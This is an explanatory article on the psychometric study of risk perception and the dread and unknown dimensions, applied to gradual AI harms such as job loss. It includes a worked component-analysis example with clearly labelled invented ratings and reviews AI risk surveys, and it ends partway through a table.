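# Where gradual AI harms fall on the dread and unknown dimensions of risk perception

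## The dread and unknown dimensions of perceived risk

Risk perception is the branch of psychology that studies which hazards worry people, which ones they live with, and which ones they want governments to control. Its central quantity is perceived risk, meaning how risky people judge a hazard to be, which often differs from the harm measured. In the late 1970s, for example, a group of American college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, ahead of cars. At the time, road accidents killed about 50,000 people a year in the United States, and no reactor accident there had killed people on anything like that scale.

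The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein developed the psychometric paradigm, a survey method for studying how people perceive risk. People rate many hazards on characteristics such as how controllable, new or fatal each one seems, and researchers then look for a few dimensions that underlie the ratings. The method usually yields a dread dimension, which is highest for uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal hazards, and an unknown dimension, which is highest for new, unobservable and delayed ones. Dread predicts which risks people want reduced better than the unknown dimension does.

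The hazards in those surveys were mostly machines, chemicals, drugs and sports. Some hazards of artificial intelligence develop more slowly, without a crash or explosion, and the two dimensions can be used to estimate how much these hazards will alarm people.

### Starr and the record of accepted risk

The research began with the question "How safe is safe enough?" In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer it in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* by using statistics instead of asking people. He assumed that, through trial, error and correction, a society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths and injuries it causes. If so, an analyst can find the balance people accept in the statistics. This is the revealed preference approach, which infers what people want from what they do. Starr compared the risk of death from several common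 industries and activities with the benefits of each.

The comparison showed two patterns. Accepted risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. People also accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit. The figure of 1,000 became famous, and it quantified the suspicion that people's tolerance for risk depends on more than the death toll.

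The weak point is the assumption underneath. What a society puts up with includes a good deal that nobody chose. A shopper who has never heard of a preservative has not weighed it against the convenience of bread that keeps, and a family may live beside a smoky factory because moving costs too much. Starr himself allowed that authorities and dogma influence the public's acceptance of involuntary risks. Doubts of this sort led Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues to put the question to people directly, in a 1978 study titled *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*

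*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a review from the early 1980s by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, calls the answers to such questionnaires expressed preferences. For most activities, people said the current level of risk was too high, which undercuts Starr's main assumption that society has already found a balance between risk and benefit. They agreed with Starr that larger benefits justify larger risks, but voluntariness was only one of several qualities that affected how much risk they would accept for a given benefit. The others included familiarity, control, catastrophic potential, fairness and the state of knowledge.

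### Mistaken death tolls explain part of the gap

People may fear the wrong hazards because they misjudge how many people each one kills. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe studies in which college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged how often 41 causes of death occur. In one study, participants were told the yearly toll of motor accidents and estimated the other 40. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents kill as many people as diseases, but diseases kill about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide kills about as many as stroke, but stroke kills about 11 times as many.

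People overestimated dramatic causes of death and underestimated unspectacular ones that claim one victim at a time. Slovic and his co-authors attributed this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event to be frequent when examples come easily to mind. Newspapers supply such examples, and two American newspapers, one on each coast, ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The public's estimates correlated fairly well with the newspapers' coverage, at about .70 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Journalists may be writing about what already worries their readers, so the influence could run in either direction.

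That finding is relevant to all slow harms, since a harm that arrives one case at a time gives people few vivid examples to remember. But faulty memory cannot fully explain how laypeople judge risk. Laypeople's estimates of annual deaths are somewhat similar to the technical estimates, but when researchers ask them to judge "risk", their answers differ from their own death estimates.

*Rating the Risks* (1979), by Slovic's group, compared how laypeople and experts judged the risk of the same thirty activities and technologies. The laypeople were students, members of the League of Women Voters, and members of the Active Club, a business and professional society. Each participant ranked the thirty items from least to most risky, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky as the lowest item. League members and students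 ranked nuclear power first, while Active Club members ranked it eighth. The experts judged nuclear power much less risky than the lay groups did, but judged X-rays, surgery, swimming and electric power riskier.

The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' scores followed those estimates so closely that the researchers concluded that experts equate an activity's risk with its annual deaths. Laypeople's scores correlated only moderately with the estimates.

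Fear of disaster accounted for some of the gap between perceived risk and deaths. Respondents also estimated deaths in an especially bad year. For nuclear power, almost 40 percent expected more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. Disaster potential could explain much or all of the gap for nuclear power. It could explain little of the gap for the rest of the list, because most of the thirty activities, such as using power mowers, have no potential for disaster.

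### From nine characteristics to two dimensions

The researchers therefore also asked about qualities that a death toll leaves out. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018) lists the nine from the 1978 study: whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon its effects appear, how well the people exposed understand it, how well science understands it, how much control people have over it, whether it is new, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, whether people have grown used to it or dread it, and how severe its consequences are.

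Respondents rated nuclear power at or near the bad extreme on all the undesirable qualities, seeing its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. Diagnostic X-rays also expose people to radiation, yet respondents rated them as more voluntary, more familiar, less catastrophic and less dreaded. Radiation alone therefore does not explain the fear of reactors. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people may fear reactors because they associate them with nuclear weapons, but this is a guess that cannot be tested with these ratings.

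Many of the nine ratings were correlated. For example, hazards that people face voluntarily also tended to seem well known and controllable. This suggests that a smaller number of qualities underlies the ratings, and the researchers looked for them using factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups ratings that rise and fall together. The analysis reduced the nine characteristics to two dimensions, which were the same for the lay groups and the experts.

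Slovic's group then extended the exercise to 81 hazards and 18 characteristics. *Perception of risk* (1987), published in *Science*, presented the resulting map, which is the version later researchers usually have in mind. Its two axes are dread risk and unknown risk.

- **Dread dimension.** At the high end are hazards that seem uncontrollable, dreaded, catastrophic, fatal, inequitable and involuntary. Danger to future generations belongs here too, as do risks that are growing or hard to reduce. At the low end are controllable hazards that people choose to face and that harm one person at a time.
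- **Unknown dimension.** At the high end are hazards whose harm people cannot observe, that are new, that neither science nor the people exposed understand well, and whose effects come late. At the low end are old, visible hazards with immediate effects.

Several studies also found a third dimension, the number of people exposed to the hazard, which the familiar map leaves out. This omission could matter for a technology as widely used as AI, since the number exposed is the one quality on which almost any AI harm would score high.

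The two axes form four quadrants. The table lists hazards in each, taken from the 1987 map and from a set of thirty that Slovic and colleagues selected to represent all four.

| | Low dread | High dread |
|---|---|---|
| **High unknown** | Saccharin, water fluoridation, microwave ovens, water chlorination, antibiotics, contraceptives | Nuclear reactors, radioactive waste, DNA technology, orbiting satellites |
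| **Low unknown** | Bicycles, power mowers, recreational boating | Nerve gas, coal mining, dams, commercial aviation |

Some of these placements look odd now. Commercial aviation is among the dreaded hazards because passengers have no control and a crash kills many people at once, although flying is far safer per mile than driving. Orbiting satellites sit beside radioactive waste. The map shows how people felt about each hazard at the time of the survey, regardless of how much harm it caused.

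Saccharin, fluoridated water and microwave ovens are instructive cases for understanding slow harms. Saccharin scores high on the unknown dimension because its effects inside the body are invisible, any damage would take years to appear, and scientists in the 1970s disagreed about whether there was any. But people did not dread it, because they could choose not to buy it and did not picture it causing a disaster. When US regulators proposed banning saccharin in 1977, after it had caused tumours in rats, the public objected and Congress blocked the ban.

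However, a delayed risk can still alarm people. Respondents also saw the risks of nuclear power as delayed, yet nuclear power has about the worst position on the map. It differs from saccharin on the dread dimension, because people feel that someone else imposes nuclear risk on them, that they cannot control it, and that it could kill thousands.

### Dread and the demand for regulation

The higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier laypeople judge it, the more they want its risk reduced, and the more they favour strict regulation. Slovic and colleagues call dread the most important factor in these attitudes. A hazard such as saccharin can be new, invisible and poorly understood without arousing much demand for action.

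In the study of thirty hazards, people's wish for risk reduction correlated .81 with perceived risk. The researchers measured this wish by asking each person for a number. A number above 1 meant that society should take serious action, such as legislation, to restrict the activity, and a number below 1 meant that the activity could become deadlier before society needed to act. Perceived risk correlated most closely with dread and with the severity of the consequences. In *Rating the Risks*, the researchers could predict the risk judgments of students and League members almost perfectly from their ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap is to kill, together with their estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

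Unlike laypeople's judgments of risk, experts' judgments bore no relation to any of the nine characteristics, even though experts rated the hazards on those characteristics much as laypeople did. Experts agreed that nuclear power is involuntary, unfamiliar and dreaded, but they left this out when they judged how risky it is and went by expected deaths. Slovic and colleagues point out that some conflicts over risk may arise because experts and laypeople mean different things by "risk". Giving the public better statistics will not settle such conflicts.

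The data on thirty hazards came from 95 laypeople in student, civic and business groups, who were not a representative sample of the United States. But researchers have found much the same dimensions with other groups of people and larger sets of hazards, and a 1987 repeat of the original survey gave similar results. Dividing nuclear power into narrower hazards, such as uranium mining, the transport of radioactive waste and reactor accidents, made little difference. Critics dispute whether two dimensions are enough, but the link between dread and the demand for regulation is among the best-supported findings from this kind of survey. Because that link is a correlation across hazards, it shows that people want dreaded hazards regulated, but not whether making a hazard seem more dreadful would increase support for regulating it.

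A hazard's position on the map is also related to its signal potential, which is how far people take a mishap as a warning of more or worse to come. Signal potential matters less for a harm with no mishaps.

### Three gradual harms from AI

A gradual AI harm builds up through many small changes, and no single event marks it. Three such harms recur in discussions of AI. Job loss happens as AI systems take over tasks and employers need fewer people, and it often takes the form of reduced hiring. Epistemic decline is a slow loss of people's ability to find out and agree on what is true. Loss of agency is a slow loss of people's control over their own decisions or institutions, as AI takes over more of both.

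Job loss, epistemic decline and loss of agency come with no annual count of deaths, so the measure that experts applied to the thirty hazards is of little use here. That leaves mostly the qualities that laypeople care about. A delayed harm that people cannot easily observe scores high on the unknown dimension, as both saccharin and radioactive waste do. But people may also feel that these harms are involuntary, unfair and beyond their control, and those feelings are part of the dread dimension. It is therefore unclear whether the three harms belong near nuclear power, near saccharin or somewhere else on the map.

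## Rating a gradual harm and calculating its position

To place a gradual AI harm on the dread and unknown dimensions, a researcher describes it in a survey item, has people rate it alongside other hazards, and reduces the ratings to two numbers. *Characterizing Perception of Ecological Risk* (McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic, 1995) sets out the usual procedure in four steps. The six steps below expand on these, with more detail on the choices that cause problems when a harm is slow and kills nobody.

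### Step 1: word the item

A survey can present the same concern as a technology ("artificial intelligence"), a consequence ("unemployment because of AI"), an event with a date ("a mass layoff because of AI") or a trend that shows only over time ("fewer junior jobs each year because of AI").

McDaniels and his co-authors mixed these levels on purpose. Their 65 items included air conditioning, the emission of ozone-depleting gases, and ozone depletion itself, to see how judgments differ along one causal chain. Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005), in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, listed the emissions but not the air conditioner or the damaged ozone layer, so that every hazard sat at the same point in its chain. Their rule is safer for comparisons. If "artificial intelligence" scores differently from "floods", part of the gap may exist because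 AI is a source of harm and a flood is a harmful event.

The type of item can also change which characteristics matter. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed ratings of technologies, products and activities that Slovic's group had collected. Catastrophic potential affected the perceived risk of technologies but not of products and activities, perhaps because the products and activities hardly differed in catastrophic potential.

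People can rate an item even if it is diffuse. The list that McDaniels and colleagues used included capitalism, consumer society and the disconnection of modern life from nature, and these items prompted much discussion and emotion in the focus groups that proposed them. The students who later rated the list saw capitalism, economic growth and reliance on technology as hard to avoid, like earthquakes and other natural hazards.

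### Step 2: choose the reference hazards

A hazard's position on the map depends on the other hazards in the survey, so the list should include some that people probably find harmless and some they probably find terrible. McDaniels and colleagues included scuba diving and outdoor recreation along with acid rain and global warming for this reason.

The thirty hazards in the 1978 study are poorly suited for comparison with AI harms because people rated them as risks of death or injury. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokolowska and Rey (2025) used a more suitable list of 24 activities, including nine new ones tied to current concerns such as global warming and fake news on the internet.

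Leaving hazards out also changes where the others fall. Gregory and Mendelsohn dropped six items, including warfare and terrorism, as inherently dangerous and outside the normal concerns of risk managers. That is reasonable for their purpose, but removing the most dreaded items lowers the average, so every remaining hazard looks more dreaded by comparison.

### Step 3: choose the characteristics

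The standard scales assume that the harm is death. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study with nearly its original wording, and four of the nine questions mention death or killing. These cover how soon death or injury follows, whether skill or diligence can prevent death or serious injury, whether the risk kills people singly or in large numbers, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. The Basel Risk Norms, a much larger set of ratings collected in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024), have three such questions, including "Is death from this risk immediate or delayed?"

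People rating the loss of junior jobs may take questions about death literally. The harm then gets the lowest scores for fatality and catastrophic potential. Both scales belong to the dread dimension, so the harm appears to cause little dread, however much people fear it. Others may read "death" as a figure of speech for losing a livelihood. The survey average mixes the two kinds of answer, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

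Researchers who study ecological risk faced a similar problem, because the scales do not fit harms such as a dying wetland either. McDaniels and colleagues asked four focus groups, which included activists, union members, academic specialists and a high school English class, what makes something risky to nature. They used the answers to build 31 scales. Some replaced human deaths with the loss of species or the suffering of animals and plants. Others covered ethics, the duration of the damage and whether it can be reversed.

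They also dropped the dread scale and asked instead how much negative emotion each item aroused. Participants had talked about sadness, anger, disgust and frustration, and some were close to tears, but nobody mentioned personal fear. The same change makes sense for gradual AI harms, because a person can be angry about the loss of entry-level work without dreading it.

Willis and colleagues drew up a list of 39 characteristics that splits control into what an individual can do and what a government can do, which is useful for harms that no single person can prevent. They left out emotion and ethics because these seemed remote from environmental impacts or hard to measure objectively. Leaving out ethics would be a mistake for a harm that follows from employers' decisions, since people may object to the decision as much as to the result.

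The table compares the usual questions with the ecological ones. The last column shows possible wordings for job loss, which no study has yet tested.

| Characteristic | Usual question | Question for ecological risks | Possible question for job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Is death immediate or delayed? | How soon will people notice effects on nature? | How soon do people's incomes suffer? |
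| Catastrophic potential | Does it kill one person at a time or many at once? | Could it cause an environmental catastrophe? | Does it cost people their jobs one at a time or many at once? |
| Severity | How fatal are the consequences? | How severe is the damage in the affected area? | How badly off are the people it affects? |
| Control | Can skill or diligence prevent death or serious injury? | How far can an individual, or a government, reduce it? | How far can a worker, or a government, prevent it? |
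| Dread | Can people think about it calmly, or do they dread it? | How much anger, fear or disgust does it arouse? | Both questions |

The dimensions a survey produces depend on the scales it uses. McDaniels and colleagues found five factors: impact on species, human benefits, impact on humans, avoidability, and knowledge of impacts. The first accounted for almost 56 percent of the variance (the differences among the ratings) and the others for 18, 9, 5 and 3 percent. Negative emotion correlated above .90 with the general riskiness of an item, while the four scales about whether society can avoid or manage the item had correlations with riskiness of only -.22 to .21. Willis and colleagues found six factors, including one for aesthetic damage. Neither group called any of its factors dread, although both found one for how well people understand the impacts. A survey with scales made for AI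 harms could also produce axes other than dread and unknown, and its results would then not fit on the 1987 map.

Financial risks look like a closer match for job loss, but there is less research to draw on. Fox-Glassman and Weber cite a 2005 study by Koonce, McAnally and Mercer that applied the dread and unknown concepts to financial decisions. People in finance usually measure risk as the variance of outcomes, meaning how widely gains and losses are spread. That measure doesn't work for a gradual harm. If the number of junior jobs fell by the same amount every year, outcomes would hardly differ from what people expected, so the decline would count as almost riskless.

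### Step 4: collect the ratings

The same people should rate the AI items and the reference hazards in one survey, so that differences between the items' ratings do not come from using different groups of raters. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey, participants rated all thirty hazards on one characteristic before moving on to the next.

Such surveys are tiring. Fox-Glassman and Weber's took about 90 minutes. The students in the ecological study by McDaniels and colleagues took two to three hours to rate 65 items on 31 scales, a total of 2,015 ratings each. Willis and colleagues shortened the task in their first study by dividing the scales among six versions of the questionnaire. With this design no participant rates everything, so researchers cannot work out how any one person sees the hazards. Willis and colleagues therefore ran a second study, in which 30 people rated 34 hazards on a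 shorter list of scales.

### Step 5: from ratings to components

The researcher first averages each hazard's ratings over all participants. The result is a grid with one row per hazard and one column per scale. Next comes standardising, which puts all the scales on a common footing:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the hazard's average rating on a scale, m is the reference hazards' average on that scale, and s is their standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a hazard from m. A z of 2 means the hazard lies two standard deviations above the average hazard. If a higher rating means a lower position on the dimension, as on Fox-Glassman and Weber's newness scale (1 is new and 7 is old), the researcher reverses the sign of z.

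The researcher then correlates each pair of scales by multiplying each hazard's two z-scores together and averaging the products over all the hazards.

Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the scales on which the hazards differ most. The next component is the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences while being uncorrelated with the first. Each component has a number called an eigenvalue, and dividing it by the number of scales gives the component's share of the variance. A common rule keeps components with eigenvalues above 1, because they account for more variance than a single scale does. McDaniels and colleagues applied this rule and kept five components. Many researchers also rotate the axes so that each scale belongs mainly to one component.

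A hazard's score on a component is:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

Each w is the weight of one scale on that component, and k is the number of scales. Researchers usually adjust the weights so that the scores have a standard deviation of 1 across the reference hazards. They name the component by judgment, for example calling it "unknown" if newness and lack of knowledge have the largest weights.

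### Step 6: read off the position, with an example

A hazard's scores on the dread and unknown components are its coordinates on the map. They mean little on their own, so the researcher looks at which familiar hazards lie nearby.

The following example uses four scales that do not mention death: voluntariness, knowledge among the people exposed, newness and dread. The ratings of the four familiar hazards are averages from Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey. **The ratings of the two AI items are invented** to show how the arithmetic works, and they are not evidence of what people think.

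Principal component analysis of the correlations that Fox-Glassman and Weber published for these four scales gives two main components. The first accounts for 63 percent of the variance. Its weights are 0.35 for involuntary, 0.35 for unknown to the people exposed, 0.38 for new and 0.09 for dreaded, so "unknown" is a fair name for it. The second accounts for 29 percent and is mostly dread, with weights of 0.81 for dreaded, 0.22 for involuntary, -0.37 for unknown to the people exposed and -0.06 for new.

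| Item | Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | Known (1) to unknown (7) to those exposed | New (1) to old (7) | Common (1) to dreaded (7) | Dread score | Unknown score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.08 | 3.59 | 3.73 | 5.28 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.88 | 2.63 | 5.47 | 4.49 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Food preservatives | 3.99 | 4.73 | 4.34 | 2.44 | -0.8 | 1.5 |
| Bicycles | 1.82 | 2.22 | 6.42 | 1.61 | -0.9 | -1.3 |
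| A mass layoff because of AI (invented) | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Fewer junior jobs each year because of AI (invented) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | -0.1 | 2.6 |

To get the layoff's dread score, start with its invented dread rating of 4.8. The thirty hazards average 2.84 on that scale, with a standard deviation of 0.92, so z is (4.8 − 2.84) / 0.92 = 2.13. The same calculation gives 3.15 for involuntary, 0.01 for unknown to the people exposed and, after the change of sign, 2.99 for new. The dread score is then:

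0.22 × 3.15 − 0.37 × 0.01 − 0.06 × 2.99 + 0.81 × 2.13 = 2.2

With these made-up ratings, the layoff is very close to nuclear power. The hiring decline has an average dread score, and the nearest of the four familiar hazards is food preservatives. Both items describe work that AI has taken over, but the wording moved the point by more than two standard deviations. About 1.4 of the drop in the dread score comes from the lower dread rating. Another 0.7 comes from the assumption that people cannot easily tell when they are victims of a hiring decline, because the weight of -0.37 lowers the dread score of hazards that people know little about. That weight reflects the thirty hazards in the survey, where the risks that the people exposed know least about, such as food colouring, arouse little dread.

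### How the reference set moves the point

The example also shows that the results depend heavily on which hazards are used to standardise the ratings in Step 2. If the researcher standardised the dread ratings on the four familiar hazards alone, the average would rise to about 3.5, because nuclear power and aviation would make up half of the set. With the same ratings, the layoff's z for dread would fall from 2.1 to 0.9, and the trend would go from 0.4 above the average to 0.2 below it.

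Ratings of newness have a similar problem. The 2013 participants rated nuclear power the newest of the thirty hazards, so almost any AI item will score very high on the unknown dimension compared with this list. The same item might look ordinary among recent digital technologies.

Positions also go out of date. Between 1978 and 2013, the average rating of handguns moved almost two points towards the catastrophic end of a seven-point scale. Fox-Glassman and Weber link such shifts to vivid news, and note that there was a mass shooting in Florida shortly before their survey. Ratings of AI harms could shift just as far after one widely reported incident.

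### The Basel Risk Norms and the problem of two dimensions

Thirty hazards is a small sample for a claim about how people see risk in general. Hussain and colleagues tested the scales on a far larger set. They had people vote on whether each of 10,351 nouns and verbs could count as a risk, then added computer-generated votes based on how close each word's meaning was to hazards from earlier studies. After removing rare words, near-duplicates and six sensitive words, they had 1,004 risks, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence.

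In one sample, 1,506 people each rated how risky or safe 100 items were, on a scale from -100 to 100. In another, 2,360 people each rated 20 items on the nine characteristics, on scales from 1 to 7. Each item therefore received about 150 ratings of riskiness and 47 on each characteristic. The ratings were very reliable, with coefficients of .995 for riskiness and .95 for the characteristics, where 1 is perfect.

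Two components together accounted for almost 80 percent of the variance in the nine characteristics, but this is limited support for the 1987 map because most of it came from the first component, which correlated .82 with perceived risk. The second explained only marginally more than the third, fourth or fifth. The first component covered dread and fatality, but some of the scales that should define the unknown dimension, including newness, were related to it at least as strongly as to the second. Hussain and colleagues conclude that the division into dread and unknown may be too simple for a large set of hazards.

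The difference between nuclear power and saccharin on the map depends on dread and unknown being separate axes. If newness and ignorance go together with dread across most hazards, then only a few unusual hazards are unknown but not dreaded, and researchers should not expect gradual AI harms to be among them just because those harms are slow and hard to see.

Together, the nine characteristics explained 81.8 percent of the variance in perceived risk among risks that the researchers had held back when fitting the model. Adding data on which words people associate with each risk raised the figure to 91.0 percent. The characteristics had missed part of each word's emotional tone and how common and familiar the word is. Two phrases for AI harms could therefore have identical ratings and still differ in perceived risk.

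The Basel Risk Norms have serious gaps for this subject. They describe each risk in only one or two words, so researchers cannot use the data to distinguish a sudden loss of jobs from a slow one. All the raters spoke English as their first language, and the survey ended on 10 October 2022, before the public launch of ChatGPT.

### What averages hide

The 81.8 percent figure describes average ratings. An average dread rating of 4 can come from a public that is mildly uneasy, or from one in which half the people answer 1 and the other half 7. The harm would have the same position on the map in both cases, even though the two publics would react to it very differently.

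Critics have raised this objection since the early 1980s. In later studies, researchers took one hazard at a time and tested whether a person's ratings of its characteristics predict how risky that person thinks it is. Willis and colleagues collect the results. Gardner and Gould found that the ratings explained an average of 29 percent of the variance in perceived risk, from 14 percent for nuclear weapons to 46 percent for handguns. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg looked at 36 hazards and found 22 percent. Even in data from Slovic's own group, the correlation between dread and riskiness fell from .68 across hazards to an average of .19 across people.

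Sjöberg attributed the high figures in the traditional studies mostly to averaging. But the critics had both stopped averaging and switched from asking why one hazard seems riskier than another to asking why one person is more worried than another. Willis and colleagues separated the effects of these changes by analysing the ratings from their 30-person study in all four combinations of these choices. The table shows how much of the variance in overall riskiness the characteristics explained.

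| | Differences among hazards | Differences among people |
|---|---|---|
| **Averaged ratings** | 81% | 66% |
| **Individual ratings** | 62% | 48% |

So the characteristics still explain most of how a typical individual ranks hazards, although the explained variance ranged from 22 to 87 percent across participants. They are worse at explaining who is worried. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm*, a separate study, also found that the two changes reduce the explained variance by similar amounts. For AI harms, the method is therefore better suited to predicting how people will rank two harms, such as mass layoffs above a hiring decline, than to predicting who will be alarmed by either.

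Some methods preserve differences between individual raters. Siegrist, Keller and Kiers (2005), in *A New Look at the Psychometric Paradigm of Perception of Hazards*, had people in Switzerland rate 26 hazards on nine characteristics in a mail survey. They used a three-way component analysis, which treats people as a third dimension of the data alongside hazards and scales. People differed in how they mentally organised the hazards, and these differences were associated with traits such as general trust. They recommend that researchers use such methods more often. A similar study of AI harms could show whether people who trust companies and governments organise the hazards differently from people who do not.

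### Repeats and rejections of the 1978 study

Modern repeats of the original survey support the two dimensions, with reservations. Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 75 people in the United States online in 2013. These participants ranked the thirty hazards much as the 1978 group had (a rank correlation of .83 for risk), and the same two dimensions explained their judgments, with dread having more influence than before. They agreed with one another less than the 1978 participants did, perhaps because they were a more diverse group. Sokolowska and Rey surveyed 382 people and found the two dimensions again in averaged ratings, even with the new hazards on the list, but found only modest support for them in individuals' ratings.

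Other hazards fit less well. *Public health crisis as a stress test* analysed Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, and found that the nine standard measures did not always group into dread and unknown. Four topics are too few for a comparison among hazards, so the analysis probably compared people rather than hazards, and the paradigm is weaker for differences among people.

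Sjöberg rejects more of the paradigm. He argues in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* that it leaves most of the variance in perceived risk and policy attitudes unexplained, and that replications prove little because nearly all of them use the same misleading method. As the four-way comparison shows, his complaint about unexplained variance is fair for differences among people but much less fair for differences among hazards.

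He also argues that novelty has little effect on perceived risk, and that researchers have not measured dread properly. Gregory and Mendelsohn's reanalysis supports him on novelty. Novelty correlated with perceived risk on its own, but did not improve the prediction once they accounted for the other characteristics. The strongest predictor was the threat to future generations. This suggests that the novelty of AI should do little by itself to make a gradual harm alarming, and that a survey of such harms should ask about future generations, which the original nine questions did not.

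In the 1978 study, the riskier people thought an activity was, the more they wanted its risk reduced. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013, this relationship was no longer statistically significant. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score of all thirty hazards, but on average they considered that level of risk acceptable. Across all the hazards, they judged the current risk acceptable in 66 percent of cases, against 40 percent in 1978. Some of the hazards have become safer since 1978, and the sample was small, so these results do not show that perceived risk has stopped driving demands for regulation. But a researcher should not assume that a harm with a high risk score will lead to such demands.

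It is better to ask about regulation directly. Willis and colleagues asked participants whether the current rules for each hazard were too lenient or too strict. Their six factors explained 76 percent of the variance in the average answers, compared with 94 percent for overall riskiness.

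## Where published ratings place AI

Researchers included AI in risk surveys before ChatGPT, but most of these surveys use scales other than dread and unknown. In some, people rate AI as a whole, and in others they rate particular things that AI might do, such as destroying jobs.

### AI as a single hazard

The clearest published position for AI on the two dimensions comes from an Italian study, *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025). In April 2025, the researchers asked 300 Italian-speaking workers to rate seven digital hazards, including generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or video). They recruited online and used a quota to make about half the sample IT workers, so people who know computers well are heavily overrepresented.

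Participants rated the riskiness of each hazard from 1 to 7, then answered nine questions similar to those in the 1978 study. The dread score was the unweighted average of five answers: whether people can control the harmful effects, how many people face the risk, whether it is common or terrifying, whether it is fatal, and whether people take it on voluntarily. The unknown score was the unweighted average of the other four: how late the effects appear, how new the risk is, how well workers know it, and how well experts know it.

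| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and bank details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Carbone and colleagues place generative AI in the quadrant with high dread and high unknown scores, where nuclear reactors sit on the 1987 map. The scores support "high unknown" much better than "high dread". Generative AI has by far the highest unknown score of the seven hazards, but its dread score ranks fourth and is only slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4. Compared with the other six hazards, it is almost exactly average on dread and more than four standard deviations above average on the unknown dimension. The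 gap on the unknown dimension is so large partly because the other six are all familiar computer hazards with similar scores, and it would probably shrink on a list that included gene editing or nuclear waste.

The dread score is also hard to interpret because it averages answers to very different questions. It includes the number of people exposed, which formed a separate dimension in several older studies. A score of 4.39 could belong to a hazard that people find terrifying but not deadly, or to an ordinary one that reaches nearly everyone.

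Generative AI came second to last on perceived risk, more than two points below phishing, although its dread score was slightly higher. Part of the gap in perceived risk probably comes from the short descriptions participants read before rating each hazard. The phishing description mentions cybercriminals who trick people into clicking on malicious links, while the generative AI description mentions original content similar to what humans create and no harm. Participants were therefore comparing a tool with several crimes, and the ratings do not measure fear of AI-written scams or faked videos, even though the paper presents all seven items as digital threats.

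Participants who dreaded generative AI more also tended to rate it as riskier, with a correlation of .47, the highest of the seven hazards. The unknown score had almost no relation to perceived risk (-.05). This matches the older finding that dread matters more, although these correlations are across individuals, and the psychometric paradigm is weakest at explaining differences between individuals.

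Knowing about computers did not make AI seem familiar. Carbone and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by the similarity of their ratings, and every group gave generative AI the highest unknown score of any threat. This included a group of mostly IT employees, who considered the other threats serious but well understood. The groups overlap a good deal, so they are better read as tendencies than as types of people. One of the paper's four authors works for the IT company that funded it, and according to the paper, the company had no role in the design or analysis.

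The Basel Risk Norms, which predate ChatGPT, also include ratings of "artificial intelligence". Far fewer people had knowingly used such a system then, so the ratings are more useful as a baseline than as a measure of current views. Researchers could ask a new sample the same nine questions to see how far the ratings have moved since Hussain and colleagues collected the first ones.

### Particular consequences of AI

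*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,100 people in Germany, comes closer to the three gradual harms. The participants roughly matched the German population in age, gender, education and region. Each rated a random 15 of 71 statements that complete the sentence "In 10 years, AI…", such as "destroys many jobs" or "improves our health", so about 230 people rated each statement. They judged how likely each outcome was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from -100 to +100, on which 0 is neutral.

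A follow-up, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and among authors of recent AI papers. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so a ten-point gap between experts and public on a single statement could easily be due to chance.

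The table shows some of the statements closest to the three harms, with two comparisons at the bottom. The scores are rounded.

| "In 10 years, AI…" | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Risk, public | Risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 57 | 49 | 46 |
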